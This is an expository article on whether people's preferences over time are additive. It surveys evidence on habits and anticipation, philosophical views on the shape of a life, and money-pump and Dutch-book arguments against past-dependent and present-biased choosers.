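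Lu and colleagues estimated parameters of 0.10 for risk and 0.56 for variation over time, and rejected the hypothesis that the two are equal. The evidence is weak because the p-value is 0.097, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and the risk parameter has a standard error of 0.51. They also calculated the certain monthly payment that Zuercher would value as much as his uncertain revenue. One model gives $120 and the other $61.6, but their introduction and results section are inconsistent about which model gives which figure.

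Even if the estimates are right, they concern Zuercher's attitudes toward risk and toward when he would learn outcomes. They suggest he preferred to learn them later. Without risk, the general model is additive too. He was also choosing on behalf of a bus company, so his decisions may be weak evidence of how he would plan his own dinners.

### Habits in spending data

Economists who study habits have more data on whether past spending matters. They usually estimate the number a in the habit formula, which sets how strong habits are. If a is 0.4, someone who spent 100 last month and spends 100 this month gets only the utility that 60 would give a person with no habit.

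Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of this number from 81 published studies. The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, 0.6 in studies of whole economies and only 0.1 in studies of individual households. The gap was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 features of the studies, such as how often the data were collected. In two well-known studies from 2000 that illustrate the gap, Jeffrey Fuhrer estimated 0.8 to 0.9 from aggregate consumption, while Karen Dynan found no evidence of habits in a panel of households. In an earlier version with 567 estimates, Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015) found no sign that journals favoured particular results.

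Both kinds of data have problems. Household surveys often cover short periods and only some spending, such as food. Aggregate data cover more spending, but researchers commonly infer habits from how well consumption growth in one period predicts growth in the next. Households that are slow to notice a pay rise could produce the same pattern without having any habits. Durable goods instead lower the estimates, because someone who buys shoes in March won't need another pair in April. This is probably why monthly data give lower estimates. Not all household estimates are small. *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, a study of American credit-card holders, puts the strength of habits based on a household's own past at 0.503.

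Some of the estimates aren't evidence for or against additivity. In models of *external habits*, the habit h is what other people consumed, and a person wants to keep up with them. The value she puts on each date depends on her neighbours' spending rather than her own earlier spending, so her preferences over her own consumption can still be additive. Estimates of external habits are about 0.2 higher on average than estimates of internal ones, so the overall average is too high as a measure of how much a person's own past matters to her.

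### Habit or anticipation

What someone wants at one date may depend on what she consumed earlier or on what she expects to consume later. A good dinner on Tuesday might be worth less because she also ate well on Monday, or Monday might be worth more because she was looking forward to Tuesday's dinner. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, proved that a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can't distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

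With one period of memory or foresight, the two models are:

- Habit: u(c₁, c₀) + ρu(c₂, c₁) + ρ²u(c₃, c₂) + …
- Anticipation: v(c₁, c₂) + ρv(c₂, c₃) + ρ²v(c₃, c₄) + …

Every term depends on consumption at two neighbouring dates, and we can assign it to either date. If we let v(c₁, c₂) be ρu(c₂, c₁), the anticipation sum becomes ρu(c₂, c₁) + ρ²u(c₃, c₂) + …, which is the habit sum without its first term. The two sums differ only at the ends, where they involve consumption before or after the record. Since Crawford and Polisson let researchers choose any values for that missing consumption, any record that fits one model also fits the other.

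The equivalence depends on their assumptions that the person foresees everything, can borrow and save freely, discounts exponentially, and has the same function u or v at every date. Researchers may be able to distinguish the models if they assume more about the shape of these functions, observe the beginning or end of her consumption, or let habits build up as a stock from the whole past.

Neither sum is additive unless the connections between dates disappear, so additivity fails whether those connections come from habit or anticipation. But if we can't tell which it is, we also can't tell whether she will stick to her plans. Suppose that on Monday she plans an expensive dinner for Tuesday, partly because she will enjoy looking forward to it. By Tuesday she has already had that enjoyment, and if she now cares only about what lies ahead, she may prefer a cheaper dinner. Someone with habits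 who ignores the past terms in her sum has no such reason to change her mind, because none of those terms depends on Tuesday's dinner. If someone carries out her plan, we can't tell from her purchases whether she was tempted to abandon it.

### Framing, errors and doubts about payment

People may judge a choice by itself rather than as part of their whole history, which psychologists call *narrow framing*. Loewenstein and Prelec found good evidence of this. When they replaced the Greek dinner with a dinner at home, students still tended to want the French dinner early when asked about it alone, and late when asked about both evenings. Most people eat at home anyway, so both questions offered a choice between practically the same histories. No ranking of histories, additive or not, explains why the answers differ.

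They also asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. The median visitor scheduled the second dinner after 8 weeks when there was no deadline, but after 26 weeks when the deadline was two years. A deadline only removes options, so it shouldn't make anybody wait longer. Apparently people spread the dinners over whatever period they are given. The visitors who planned five Saturdays may have done the same, without considering what they would have eaten the week before.

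Errors could also explain part of the lobster result. About half the visitors picked each option in the lobster question, as we would expect if they had chosen at random. But a person with additive preferences has an equally strong reason to postpone the French dinner in both questions, so errors explain the result only if the lobster made the choice more confusing or made people care less about getting it right.

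Errors are a less plausible explanation for the results of the coin-toss experiment. Almost 40% of the students at some point bought a bundle they could have had more cheaply by swapping heads and tails, but these mistakes usually cost little. Random mistakes also don't explain why many more students' choices fit a preference for keeping good payments apart than a preference for having them together, since the experiment tests both equally strictly.

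Doubt about being paid is not a good explanation either. Someone who thinks the later payment has a one in ten chance of not arriving will value it less, but if that chance is independent of the coin, she still shouldn't care which side of the coin the payment depends on. Lanier and colleagues also paid with post-dated cheques and gave every student a small payment on both dates, so that collecting money later would be no extra trouble.

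A more serious problem is that students can save money. Suppose a student puts both payments in the bank and spends them gradually. She then cares about the total she wins, and if she dislikes risk, she would rather win something on both heads and tails than everything on heads, even if her preferences over consumption are additive. The students' purchases fit this explanation fairly well. When the price of one payment changed, demand for the other payment on the same side of the coin changed much more than demand for the payment at the same date on the other side. Lanier and colleagues defend using money by citing evidence that people tend to spend modest gains when they receive them.

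### When imagining the future takes effort

People might also fail to give each future date the attention it deserves. In Noor and Takeoka's *Constrained Optimal Discounting* (2026), a person can care more about a future date by making an effort to imagine it, and larger rewards justify more effort. Her preferences are additive if she has enough capacity to choose the effort for each date separately. Otherwise, more effort on one date leaves less for the others.

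They consider someone who prefers $300 at date 2 to $100 now. If she will also get $200 at date 1 whichever she chooses, she may prefer the $100. To illustrate, suppose each $100 is worth 1, giving a future date the weight d uses d² of her capacity, and her capacity is ¼. With only one future payment, she can give it a weight of 0.5, so the $300 is worth 1.5, more than the $100. With $200 at date 1 and $300 at date 2, her best weights are about 0.28 and 0.42, for a total of about 1.80. If she instead takes the $100 now and the $200 at date 1, she can give the $200 a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2.

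Noor and Takeoka offer a theory but no new data. In their model, what someone consumes today doesn't affect how she ranks the futures ahead of her, so the model couldn't explain why the curry eater wants pasta on Tuesday. But it shows that someone can violate additivity because she can't think hard about every date, even if she has no view about how what she consumes on different dates should fit together. It's doubtful whether she would endorse her choices if thinking were easier.

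### Whether the order of a life matters

Whether the goodness of a life is additive is a separate question from whether people's preferences are. David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the goodness of a life is not additive. He imagines one life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and contentment, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. Even if both lives contain the same total of momentary well-being, most people would think the improving life better.

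That example doesn't refute additivity by itself, since the later years might count for more. Velleman has a better example, in which a person has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy years. In one version she divorces and is happy with someone else, and she regards the first ten years as wasted. In the other she and her husband work through their troubles, and she regards those years as the foundation of her happiness. Her well-being could be the same at every moment in both versions, but Velleman thinks the second life goes better because her early suffering contributed to her later happiness. If he's right, no formula, additive or not, can calculate the value of her life from her well-being at each moment alone.

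A defender of additivity could reply that the happy years are better in themselves when they redeem earlier troubles. John Broome treats people similarly in *Weighing Goods* (1991), where he counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so that the value of a society can still be a sum over its members. The same approach to times gives a sum with one term per date. As with the habit formula, this sum isn't additive in the sense that matters here, because the term for a happy year depends on what happened years before.

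Broome himself rejects separability between times as a general principle. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he objects that it leaves out the value of a long life. Suppose that in one history a single person lives for eighty years, and in another two people live for forty years each, one after the other. In both histories one person is alive at every moment, and we can suppose that she is always equally well off. If we judge each moment separately, the two histories are equally good, even though in one of them somebody died at forty. Broome is more sympathetic to adding up well-being over time when the lives being compared are the same length, but he treats this as a default assumption that a good enough argument about the shape of a life could overturn.

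## Whether a money pump can catch preferences that depend on the past

Suppose someone cares how her dinners, or the years of her life, fit together. To pump money out of her, a trader has to get her to pay for a change and then pay again to undo it. What she wants on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday, which seems to give him a chance to do this. Whether he can depends on how her preferences on Tuesday fit with those she had on Monday. We assume here that each option's result is certain.

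### When later preferences continue earlier ones

Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, asked when a naive planner, who makes a new plan at each date and carries out only its first step, ends up doing what she planned at the start. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, restate the answer for three dates. Let U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃) represent her preferences at date 1. Let U₂(c₂, c₃ | c₁) represent her preferences at date 2, when c₁ is already in the past. The bar means "given", so at date 2 she ranks pairs (c₂, c₃), but how she ranks them may depend on c₁. Her plans are consistent at all prices and incomes exactly when, for each c₁, there is an increasing function T such that

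U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃) = T(U₂(c₂, c₃ | c₁))

The criterion includes the function T because only the order of the numbers matters. To apply the criterion, we take her date-1 ranking of histories and cross out every history that doesn't begin with what she actually consumed. The order of the remaining histories is the continuation of her date-1 preferences, and at date 2 she must rank her possible futures in that order.

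Any ranking of histories can meet this criterion, additive or not, because she only has to keep using it. As Selden and Wei note, economists usually specify U₁ alone and treat its continuation as U₂, so tastes can't change in their models. She then sticks to her plan, whatever the form of U₁. Suppose that she chose the best history she could afford, but at date 2 she prefers some other affordable future to the one she planned. Putting that future after what she consumed at date 1 gives an affordable history that she ranks above the one she chose, which contradicts the assumption that she chose the best.

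Similar reasoning shows that no trader can pump her. Whenever he offers a trade, the history she will have if she accepts and the one she will have if she refuses share the same past. She accepts only if she ranks the first higher, fee included. Each trade she accepts therefore moves her up a fixed ranking, so she can't end up with the history she started with minus some money, which ranks lower. She doesn't need foresight for this. If she treats each offer as the last, she may miss a better one later, but she won't end up worse off than if she had refused them all.

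The argument assumes that she ranks whole histories without cycles and that her ranking stays the same over time. These assumptions are enough to protect her, but they aren't necessary. In *On money pumps* (2001), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. So if a trader fails to pump someone, we can't conclude that the person has a ranking of histories.

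### A chooser who forgets

The preference U = c₁c₂ + c₂c₃, in which the future isn't separable from the past, is a good test. Suppose someone with this preference consumes 3 at date 1 and is due to consume 4.5 at each of dates 2 and 3, which scores 33.75. A trader offers her 6 and then 3 instead, which scores 36. This is the best way to divide the 9 units between the two dates. Given c₁ = 3, U equals c₂ × (3 + c₃), and these two factors add up to 12, so their product is largest when both are 6.

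She accepts, and pays a fee of 0.1 out of her consumption at date 3. At date 2, the trader offers to reverse the swap for another 0.1. What she does now depends on whether she remembers date 1. If she forgets it, she ranks her options by c₂c₃ alone. Leaving the fees aside, 4.5 and 4.5 then scores 20.25, and 6 and 3 scores only 18. With the fees, the scores are:

| At date 2 | Keep 6, then 2.9 | Swap to 4.5, then 4.3 | What she does |
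|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers consuming 3 | 35.4 | 32.85 | Refuses |
| She forgets | 17.4 | 19.35 | Pays to swap back |

If she forgets, the trader pumps her, because she ends up with 4.5 and then 4.3 when she could have had 4.5 and 4.5 by ignoring him. If she remembers, she pays one fee, gets a history she prefers, and refuses the second trade.

Both versions of her have the same non-separable preference at date 1, but the trader can exploit only the one who forgets date 1, so the preference alone isn't enough. Once she forgets, she ranks her options by c₂c₃, which is how her own formula would rank them if she had consumed nothing at date 1. Her preferences fail the criterion because c₂c₃ and 3c₂ + c₂c₃ rank her options in opposite orders, so no increasing function can turn one into the other. The trader could exploit her just as well if she remembered date 1 but her tastes had changed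 so that it no longer mattered to her.

His profit is limited, though, because once she has swapped back, she is happy with 4.5 and 4.3, and he can't sell her the first trade again unless her memory returns. The dean in the job-offer example could repeat his cycle of trades as often as he liked.

If she knows at date 1 that she will forget, she sees that the first swap would lead to the second, so she refuses it. She pays no fees, but her history scores only 33.75, when someone with a better memory could have paid one fee and had 35.4.

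A cleverer trader can still get money from her. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes one way, called the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean first asks her to pay a fee to keep it. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for B, and if she refuses again, he will offer C. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. So at the second step she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first step, she is therefore choosing between A less the fee and B. She prefers A even after the fee, so she pays to keep a contract she already had.

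The same method works on forgetfulness. Suppose the woman is due to receive 6 at date 2 and 3 at date 3, and the trader tells her that at date 2 he will offer her 4.5 and 4.4 instead. She knows that she will have forgotten date 1 by then and will accept, since 19.8 is more than 18. By her present ranking, the trade would bring her down from 36 to 33.3. The trader promises not to make the offer if she gives him 0.1 units of her date-3 consumption. She should agree, and would give up to 0.45, although she could have kept everything by turning down both offers. If she expected to remember date 1, she wouldn't give him anything, because she would know that she would refuse the trade. She could also protect herself by leaving a note of how much she consumed at date 1, provided that she will still care about that amount when she reads it.

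### How much she has to remember

Blackorby and colleagues also show that naive planning is consistent only if the future is separable from the present, which sounds like a much stricter condition. The woman who remembers date 1 is consistent without satisfying it, so the two results seem to conflict.

Whether an agent needs separable preferences to be consistent over time depends on whether her preferences at date 2 may depend on c₁, what happened at date 1. If they may, she can start with any ranking of the sequences (c₁, c₂, c₃) and stay consistent by continuing to follow it at date 2. Suppose instead that she has no memory and at date 2 ranks pairs (c₂, c₃) by a single function V, whatever c₁ was. To be consistent, she must already have ranked them by V at date 1, whatever c₁ was going to be. Her utility function must therefore have the form f(c₁, V(c₂, c₃)), which means that the future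 is separable from the past.

Even a memoryless chooser doesn't need additivity. Take the preference

U = c₁ + (√c₂ + √c₃)²

and suppose she has 9 and then 1 to look forward to. A trader offers 5 and then 5. She accepts, because the part of U that concerns the last two dates rises from 16 to 20. At date 2 she has forgotten date 1, but she still prefers 5 and 5, and she would whether she had consumed nothing or a hundred units. He can't sell her the reverse trade. Yet her preferences aren't additive, because dates 1 and 2 aren't separable from date 3.

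The link between those dates makes her vulnerable in a different way. She prefers 14 and then 1 at dates 1 and 2 to 10 and then 4 if nothing will follow at date 3, but has the opposite preference if 9 will. Suppose that she holds 10 and then 4 and wrongly expects nothing at date 3. A trader who knows that 9 is coming can charge her to swap to 14 and then 1, tell her about the 9, and charge her again to swap back, all before she has consumed anything. If her preferences were additive, the news wouldn't change which of the two she wanted, and the trick would fail. But the trader is exploiting her ignorance, and people with additive preferences can lose money in similar ways. A man who sells his umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast may well buy it back at a higher price.

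Other people fall in between and need to remember only some of their past. In the habit model, a person needs only the current level of her habit, and if that level equals yesterday's consumption, she can forget everything before yesterday. She may not even have to recall it consciously. A smoker who can't say how many cigarettes she had yesterday still feels the craving, and the curry eater would probably notice that she was tired of curry even if she couldn't remember why. So people whose tastes depend on the past in this bodily way are harder to pump than one might expect from the arithmetic. But the past can also matter to someone as part of a story, as in David Velleman's example of the marriage that survives ten bad years. If the wife forgot those years, she couldn't tell from anything she felt today that they had led to her present happiness.

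### Paying for variety

Someone with a good memory can still look as if she is being money-pumped. Suppose a canteen serves a woman the same dinner as the night before unless she pays one unit to switch between curry and pasta. She likes the two equally, but a dinner that differs from the previous night's is worth three units more to her. She has curry on Monday. Her options for Monday to Thursday are as follows.

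| Switches | Example | Value of variety | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Curry, curry, curry, curry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Curry, curry, pasta, pasta | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Curry, pasta, pasta, curry | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Curry, pasta, curry, pasta | 9 | 3 | 6 |

She pays to switch every evening. An observer who records only what she gave up and what she got will note that she paid to exchange curry for pasta on Tuesday and pasta for curry on Wednesday. She seems to prefer each dish to the other, and on Wednesday evening she has curry again and is two units poorer, much like the candidate in the dean's office.

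The observer has left out the previous evening's dinner. If we include it, she has one stable preference, for whichever dish she didn't have the night before. She could have spent less by switching less often, but she prefers the history she got to every one of those cheaper histories. If the canteen raised its price above three units, she would stop switching.

Gustafsson's definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments* make the difference between the lover of variety and the forgetful woman precise. He calls one option a *souring* of another if it is the same except that it is certainly worse in some respect the person cares about. His pumps rest on the principle that a rational person who knows what she faces doesn't end up with a souring of what she would have had by walking away. The forgetful woman ends up with 4.5 and then 4.3, which is a souring of 4.5 and 4.5. The lover of variety doesn't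 end up with a souring, because she would have had four curries if she had walked away, and what she gets isn't four curries minus three units. The canteen profits from her as any restaurant profits from its customers.

To test whether a diner's preferences really are cyclic, a trader should offer her complete menus in advance. On Sunday he could give her one of three menus for the week and let her pay to exchange it. If she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, he can get her to pay for a series of swaps that returns her to the menu she started with, before she has eaten anything. Her love of variety can't explain these swaps, because each menu already lists every dinner of the week and her past meals are the same at every swap.

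The trader has to make these offers before Monday's dinner. By Tuesday nobody can change what the agent ate on Monday, so if the three menus begin with different dinners, the trader can no longer lead her through the cycle. Most of the time, then, traders can't exploit a cycle among histories. But Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality. If so, it's enough that somebody could have made the offers on Sunday. Gustafsson admits that this is a substantial assumption, since some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order that a pump needs.

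Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the dean doesn't need to make a series of offers, because if she offered all three contracts at once, the candidate would prefer another to whichever one she took. Adrian Piper replies in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If only choices reveal preferences, then the contract the candidate takes is the one she most prefers, and her preferences can conflict only if she chooses on several occasions. Piper takes this view of preference from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who introduced the example, but has argued against it elsewhere. Without this view the reply fails, because the candidate could have cyclic preferences before she chooses anything.

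If Piper is right, though, nobody can find a cycle without deciding which options offered at different times count as the same. This is easy when the dean takes back a contract and reoffers it ten minutes later, but much harder when the options are curry on Monday and curry on Wednesday.

Piper also discusses a remedy from Frederick Schick (1986), who suggests that the candidate look back, notice the pattern in her swaps, and stop. This may save her money, but she still prefers A to B when she refuses to pay for A. By contrast, the woman who remembers consuming 3 at date 1 doesn't want the second trade, so she doesn't have to hold herself back.

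### If the past counts, can anyone be irrational?

In the cases so far, dependence on the past has legitimately explained behaviour that looked cyclic. But anyone can offer this explanation, as the candidate would if she claimed that the A she paid for isn't the A she started with. For anything a person does, we can invent a ranking of histories that makes it best, by giving a score of 1 to the history she brings about and 0 to all the others. We could do this even for the forgetful woman, if we count the trades as part of her history. Since nobody who follows a ranking of histories can be the victim of a money pump, it would seem to follow that nobody can be a victim of one.

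This is correct as a point about behaviour alone, so people who want to keep the money pump as a test must restrict how we may describe the outcomes.

In *Weighing Goods*, John Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that this is a cycle. He says that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down a mountaineering trip, but not if he has only turned down Rome, so he ranks the two ways of staying at home differently. Broome accepts this defence only if it is rational for Maurice to care about the difference.

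Gustafsson's own rule, which asks whether rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, is closely related. He extends the example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose that Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. His preferences are then cyclic again, but no trader can exploit them, because if someone offers him mountaineering, Rome isn't the only alternative. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about what else was on offer, so we should describe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward. Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so a pump is possible.

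The same step is useful for preferences over time. On Tuesday, nobody can offer a woman the choice between pasta after a curry and pasta after pasta, because Monday's dinner is already fixed. But if she cares about having a change, we can describe the options as a dinner that is a change and a dinner that isn't, and she will face that choice on many evenings. If she wants a change this week and pays to avoid one next week, she can't explain both choices by her love of variety.

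Broome's rule gives plausible results in most of the cases. Yesterday's curry can justify wanting pasta tonight, because a second curry would be less enjoyable. We could describe this case without mentioning the past, by calling tonight's options pasta and a rather dull curry. We do need to mention the past for Craig Callender's diner, who doesn't want fish twice in a row even if the second fish would taste just as good. Her preference is justified only if the pattern of her meals is worth caring about for its own sake. In the candidate's case, it's hard to see how having held two other contracts for a few minutes could make a full professorship any worse.

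The rule is harder to apply to differences that come in small steps. Gustafsson considers someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires her to be indifferent whenever she can't taste a difference, then one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, so one should count as the same as three, which it isn't. He replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three and two doesn't. The curry eater could have the same problem with time. She may not notice whether her last curry was six or seven days ago, though she would notice whether it was yesterday or a month ago. On Gustafsson's answer, we can count six days and seven as different pasts, since she could tell them apart by comparing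 each with other gaps.

A more serious difficulty is that we now need to know what is reasonable before we can say who has been exploited. Someone who thinks it is silly to care about yesterday's dinner will treat curry on Monday and curry on Wednesday as the same outcome and conclude that the canteen is pumping its customer, while someone who thinks it is sensible will conclude that she is buying variety. Watching her pay can't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what she paid for each dinner.

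In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Nenad Filipović criticises the general strategy of protecting requirements of rationality, such as transitivity, from counterexamples by describing the outcomes in more detail. Filipović discusses Broome's warning that this can leave the requirements with no content.

Broome used that warning to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that rationality governs how a person's preferences fit together but not what she prefers. He argued that rationality can't govern one without the other, because we can't tell whether Maurice's preferences fit together until we decide which differences he may care about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humeans, arguing that standard decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the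 person choosing, and doesn't assess whether that description is legitimate. If the woman in the canteen cares about last night's dinner, it belongs in the description, and whether she ought to care is a question for some other theory.

This seems right for the main cases here. The lover of variety says she cares about the order of her dinners, and the forgetful woman has no interest in trading for its own sake, so we can tell them apart without deciding what anyone ought to want. It helps less with a person who loses money and then insists she enjoyed the trading. We can only doubt her sincerity, while Broome could ask whether her enjoyment is a good enough reason.

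### Ranking the whole history of the world

Some people hold that all preferences are about complete histories of the world, and that anything less detailed is a convenient simplification. On this view, a person who happily pays to go from A to B to C and back to A, forever, is rational because she likes histories of that kind.

Others find this hard to believe. Nobody chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of her life, and anyone who did would have to work out her preference from how much she wanted particular events. Preferences about particular events are the ones people know they have. And if preferences over histories may take any form, the money pump never tested anything, and it's odd that so many people have taken it seriously.

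The first complaint has a fairly good answer. Someone who ranks histories is indifferent to nearly all their details, so she can group together all the histories in which she has pasta on Tuesday after curry on Monday, and compare that group with others. Valuing each dinner separately and adding up the results isn't a neutral alternative, because it assumes that the dinners don't affect each other's value.

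In answer to the second complaint, the pump still tests people whose groups are broad enough. If a person doesn't care which trades she made along the way, the Sunday menus will expose any cycle in her preferences. That probably covers almost everyone, since few people care about having swapped one printed menu for another. The test also has a version without a trader. If someone has cyclic preferences among three menus, whenever she settles on one she will notice another she likes better, and she may waste all of Sunday switching between them. Caring about the past doesn't cause this problem, because the past is fixed on any given evening, and a person who ranks histories can look for the best way to continue the one she is in.

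We can also judge a proposed ranking by how well it predicts what a person will do next. The ranking that gives a score of 1 to whatever she did can't do this, because we can't write it down until she has finished. The claim that the woman in the canteen will pay up to three units for a change of dinner is short and could easily be wrong. It implies that she will pay two units for pasta if she had curry the night before, that she will refuse to pay four, and that she will pay nothing to have the same dish twice.

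## Changing tastes and exploitation in markets

The forgetful woman paid to undo a trade because she ranked her options differently at date 2 than at date 1. The same can happen to someone with *present bias*, who gives extra weight to what happens today, like the man who counted all later payments at half their value.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a present-biased man who lives for three dates. At date 1 he ranks streams by

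U₁ = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and at date 2 he ranks what remains by

U₂ = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

At date 1 he cares equally about dates 2 and 3, but at date 2 he cares twice as much about date 2 as about date 3. Both formulas are sums with one term per date, so his preferences are additive at each date. But his later preferences don't continue his earlier ones, so he fails Blackorby and colleagues' criterion for consistent plans. He is also naive, because he expects that he will still care equally about dates 2 and 3 when date 2 arrives.

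### Two trades with a monopolist

The man is due to receive 3 units at date 1, 2 at date 2 and 1 at date 3. At each date, a single trader makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The first trader offers him 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. He values this exactly as much as what he has, so he accepts. He consumes the 2.91, and at date 2 a trader offers him 1.84 and 0.92 in place of the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, which he is again just willing to accept.

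| What he holds | With a monopolist | In a competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With the monopolist, he ends up with less at every date and loses about a third of a unit in total. Economists who write about this call it a Dutch book, even though it involves no bets.

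In the competitive market, the man can exchange a unit at any date for a unit at any other. At date 1 he wants to spend half of his 6 units immediately and divide the rest equally between dates 2 and 3. At date 2 he has 3 units left and wants twice as much at date 2 as at date 3, so he trades back to 2 and 1. He changes his mind in this market too, but he loses nothing by it. The monopolist sets a price at which the man is barely willing to trade, and so takes all of what the man sees as the gain from trading. A trader with competitors can't do this, because someone else would offer better terms.

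Laibson makes the same point with apples. Someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save his life can still buy one at the usual price. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer will charge him much more.

Foresight also protects the man in this example. If he is sophisticated, he knows that whatever he holds for dates 2 and 3, he will end up with twice as much at date 2 as at date 3. The cheapest stream with that pattern that he would accept in place of 3, 2 and 1 is the same stream, so the trader can't make a profit.

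He is less safe if he starts with 3, 1.5 and 1.5. At date 2, he would accept a monopolist's offer of 1.89 and 0.94 for the last two dates. A trader could therefore charge him up to 0.33 units at date 1 for a promise to stay away, just as one could charge the forgetful woman. Laibson's model has a sequence of monopolists, and the first can't make promises for the second.

### Why a competitive market protects him

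Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition gives this protection to many people besides the man in the example. Selden and Wei set out the theorem for three dates, with these assumptions:

- At each date, a consumer ranks streams by a sum of one function per date. Each function is continuous, strictly increasing and strictly concave, so she always wants more but values each extra unit less. The functions can change in any way between date 1 and date 2.
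- Everyone knows the current and future prices, and these stay fixed. For example, date-3 consumption costs the same whether she buys it at date 1 or at date 2.
- The economy is in competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and nobody can set prices.

The preferences that Laibson and Yariv call time-separable in their first assumption are additive in the stricter sense used here. Consumers can believe anything about how they will behave later. Under these assumptions, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, which is what she was due to receive at each date.

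A rough argument starts from the fact that trades at fixed prices exchange things of equal market value, so they can't reduce a person's wealth. If she ended up with less at one date and no more at any other, she must have left some of her wealth unspent. But with additive preferences, she would do better to consume that wealth at date 1. Her preferences at date 2 don't depend on what she consumed at date 1, so her later consumption would be the same as if she had left the wealth unspent.

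In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books become plausible again when trades have a cost, but only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose each trade costs the present-biased man 0.05 units of date-3 consumption. If he is naive, he can trade to 1.5 and 1.5 and back again, and finish with 3, 2 and 0.9. If he is sophisticated, he doesn't make the first trade.

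The theorem weakens an argument that economists have used to dismiss unusual preferences. Laibson describes two versions of the argument. In the first, people whose preferences expose them to Dutch books go bankrupt, so they hardly affect the economy. In the second, we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty, so few people can have such preferences. Both versions fail if most trade takes place in competitive markets, because people with changing tastes can then keep their money.

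### Throwing wealth away

The theorem fails if the assumption of additive preferences is dropped. Laibson and Yariv show this with an example that Selden and Wei adapt to three dates:

U₁ = c₃

U₂ = ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. At date 1 the woman in this example cares only about date 3. At date 2 she also wants to consume straight away, and how strongly she wants this depends on what she consumed at date 1.

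Let α be 0.5 and every price be 1. Suppose she consumes nothing at date 1 and has 0.8 units of wealth left at date 2. If she moves a little consumption from date 3 to date 2, she gains that amount directly, but the total inside the logarithm falls by half that amount. This loss matters more the smaller the total is, so she keeps moving consumption to date 2 until the total falls to 0.5. She then consumes 0.6 at date 2 and leaves 0.2 for date 3.

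If she has only 0.5 units at date 2, the total is already 0.5 before she moves anything, so she leaves all of it for date 3. She therefore ends up with more at date 3 if she reaches date 2 with less. If she foresees this at date 1, she'll want to get rid of 0.3 units.

| What she does at date 1 | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves all 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Destroys 0.3 and saves the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
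| Consumes 0.3 and saves the rest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

She can't consume the 0.3 instead, because consumption at date 1 also counts towards the total inside the logarithm, so at date 2 she would feel free to consume everything she had left. If she was originally due to receive 0.8 at date 3 and nothing earlier, she ends up with 0.5 and still nothing earlier. She would give the other 0.3 to anyone willing to take it.

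This calculation takes the prices as given, so it shows only why she would want to destroy wealth. It isn't the equilibrium in the paper by Laibson and Yariv, who also find endowments, a value of α and equilibrium prices at which such a person consumes less than her endowment is worth.

The example can still work if she cares about dates 1 and 2 from the start, which the theorem also requires. Suppose she gives each of them a tenth of the weight she gives date 3. Saving everything then scores 0.26, destroying 0.3 scores 0.5, and consuming 0.3 scores 0.08, so she still destroys 0.3.

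Two features of her date-2 preferences together cause the loss. First, she consumes less at date 3 when she is richer at date 2. This can't happen if her date-2 preferences are additive and the utility function for each date is strictly concave, because extra wealth would raise her consumption at both dates. Second, her date-2 preferences depend on what she consumed at date 1. Without this dependence, she could safely consume the surplus at date 1. The curry eater's preferences also depend on the past, but her tastes don't change. When tastes do change, a failure of separability can determine whether someone loses wealth.

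Foresight has the opposite effect here to its effect with the monopolist. A naive woman with the same preferences expects to save the whole 0.8 for date 3, so she doesn't destroy anything. At date 2 she changes her mind and consumes 0.6, then consumes the remaining 0.2 at date 3. Selden and Wei note that naive consumers in these markets always spend all their wealth, so they can't be victims of a Dutch book.

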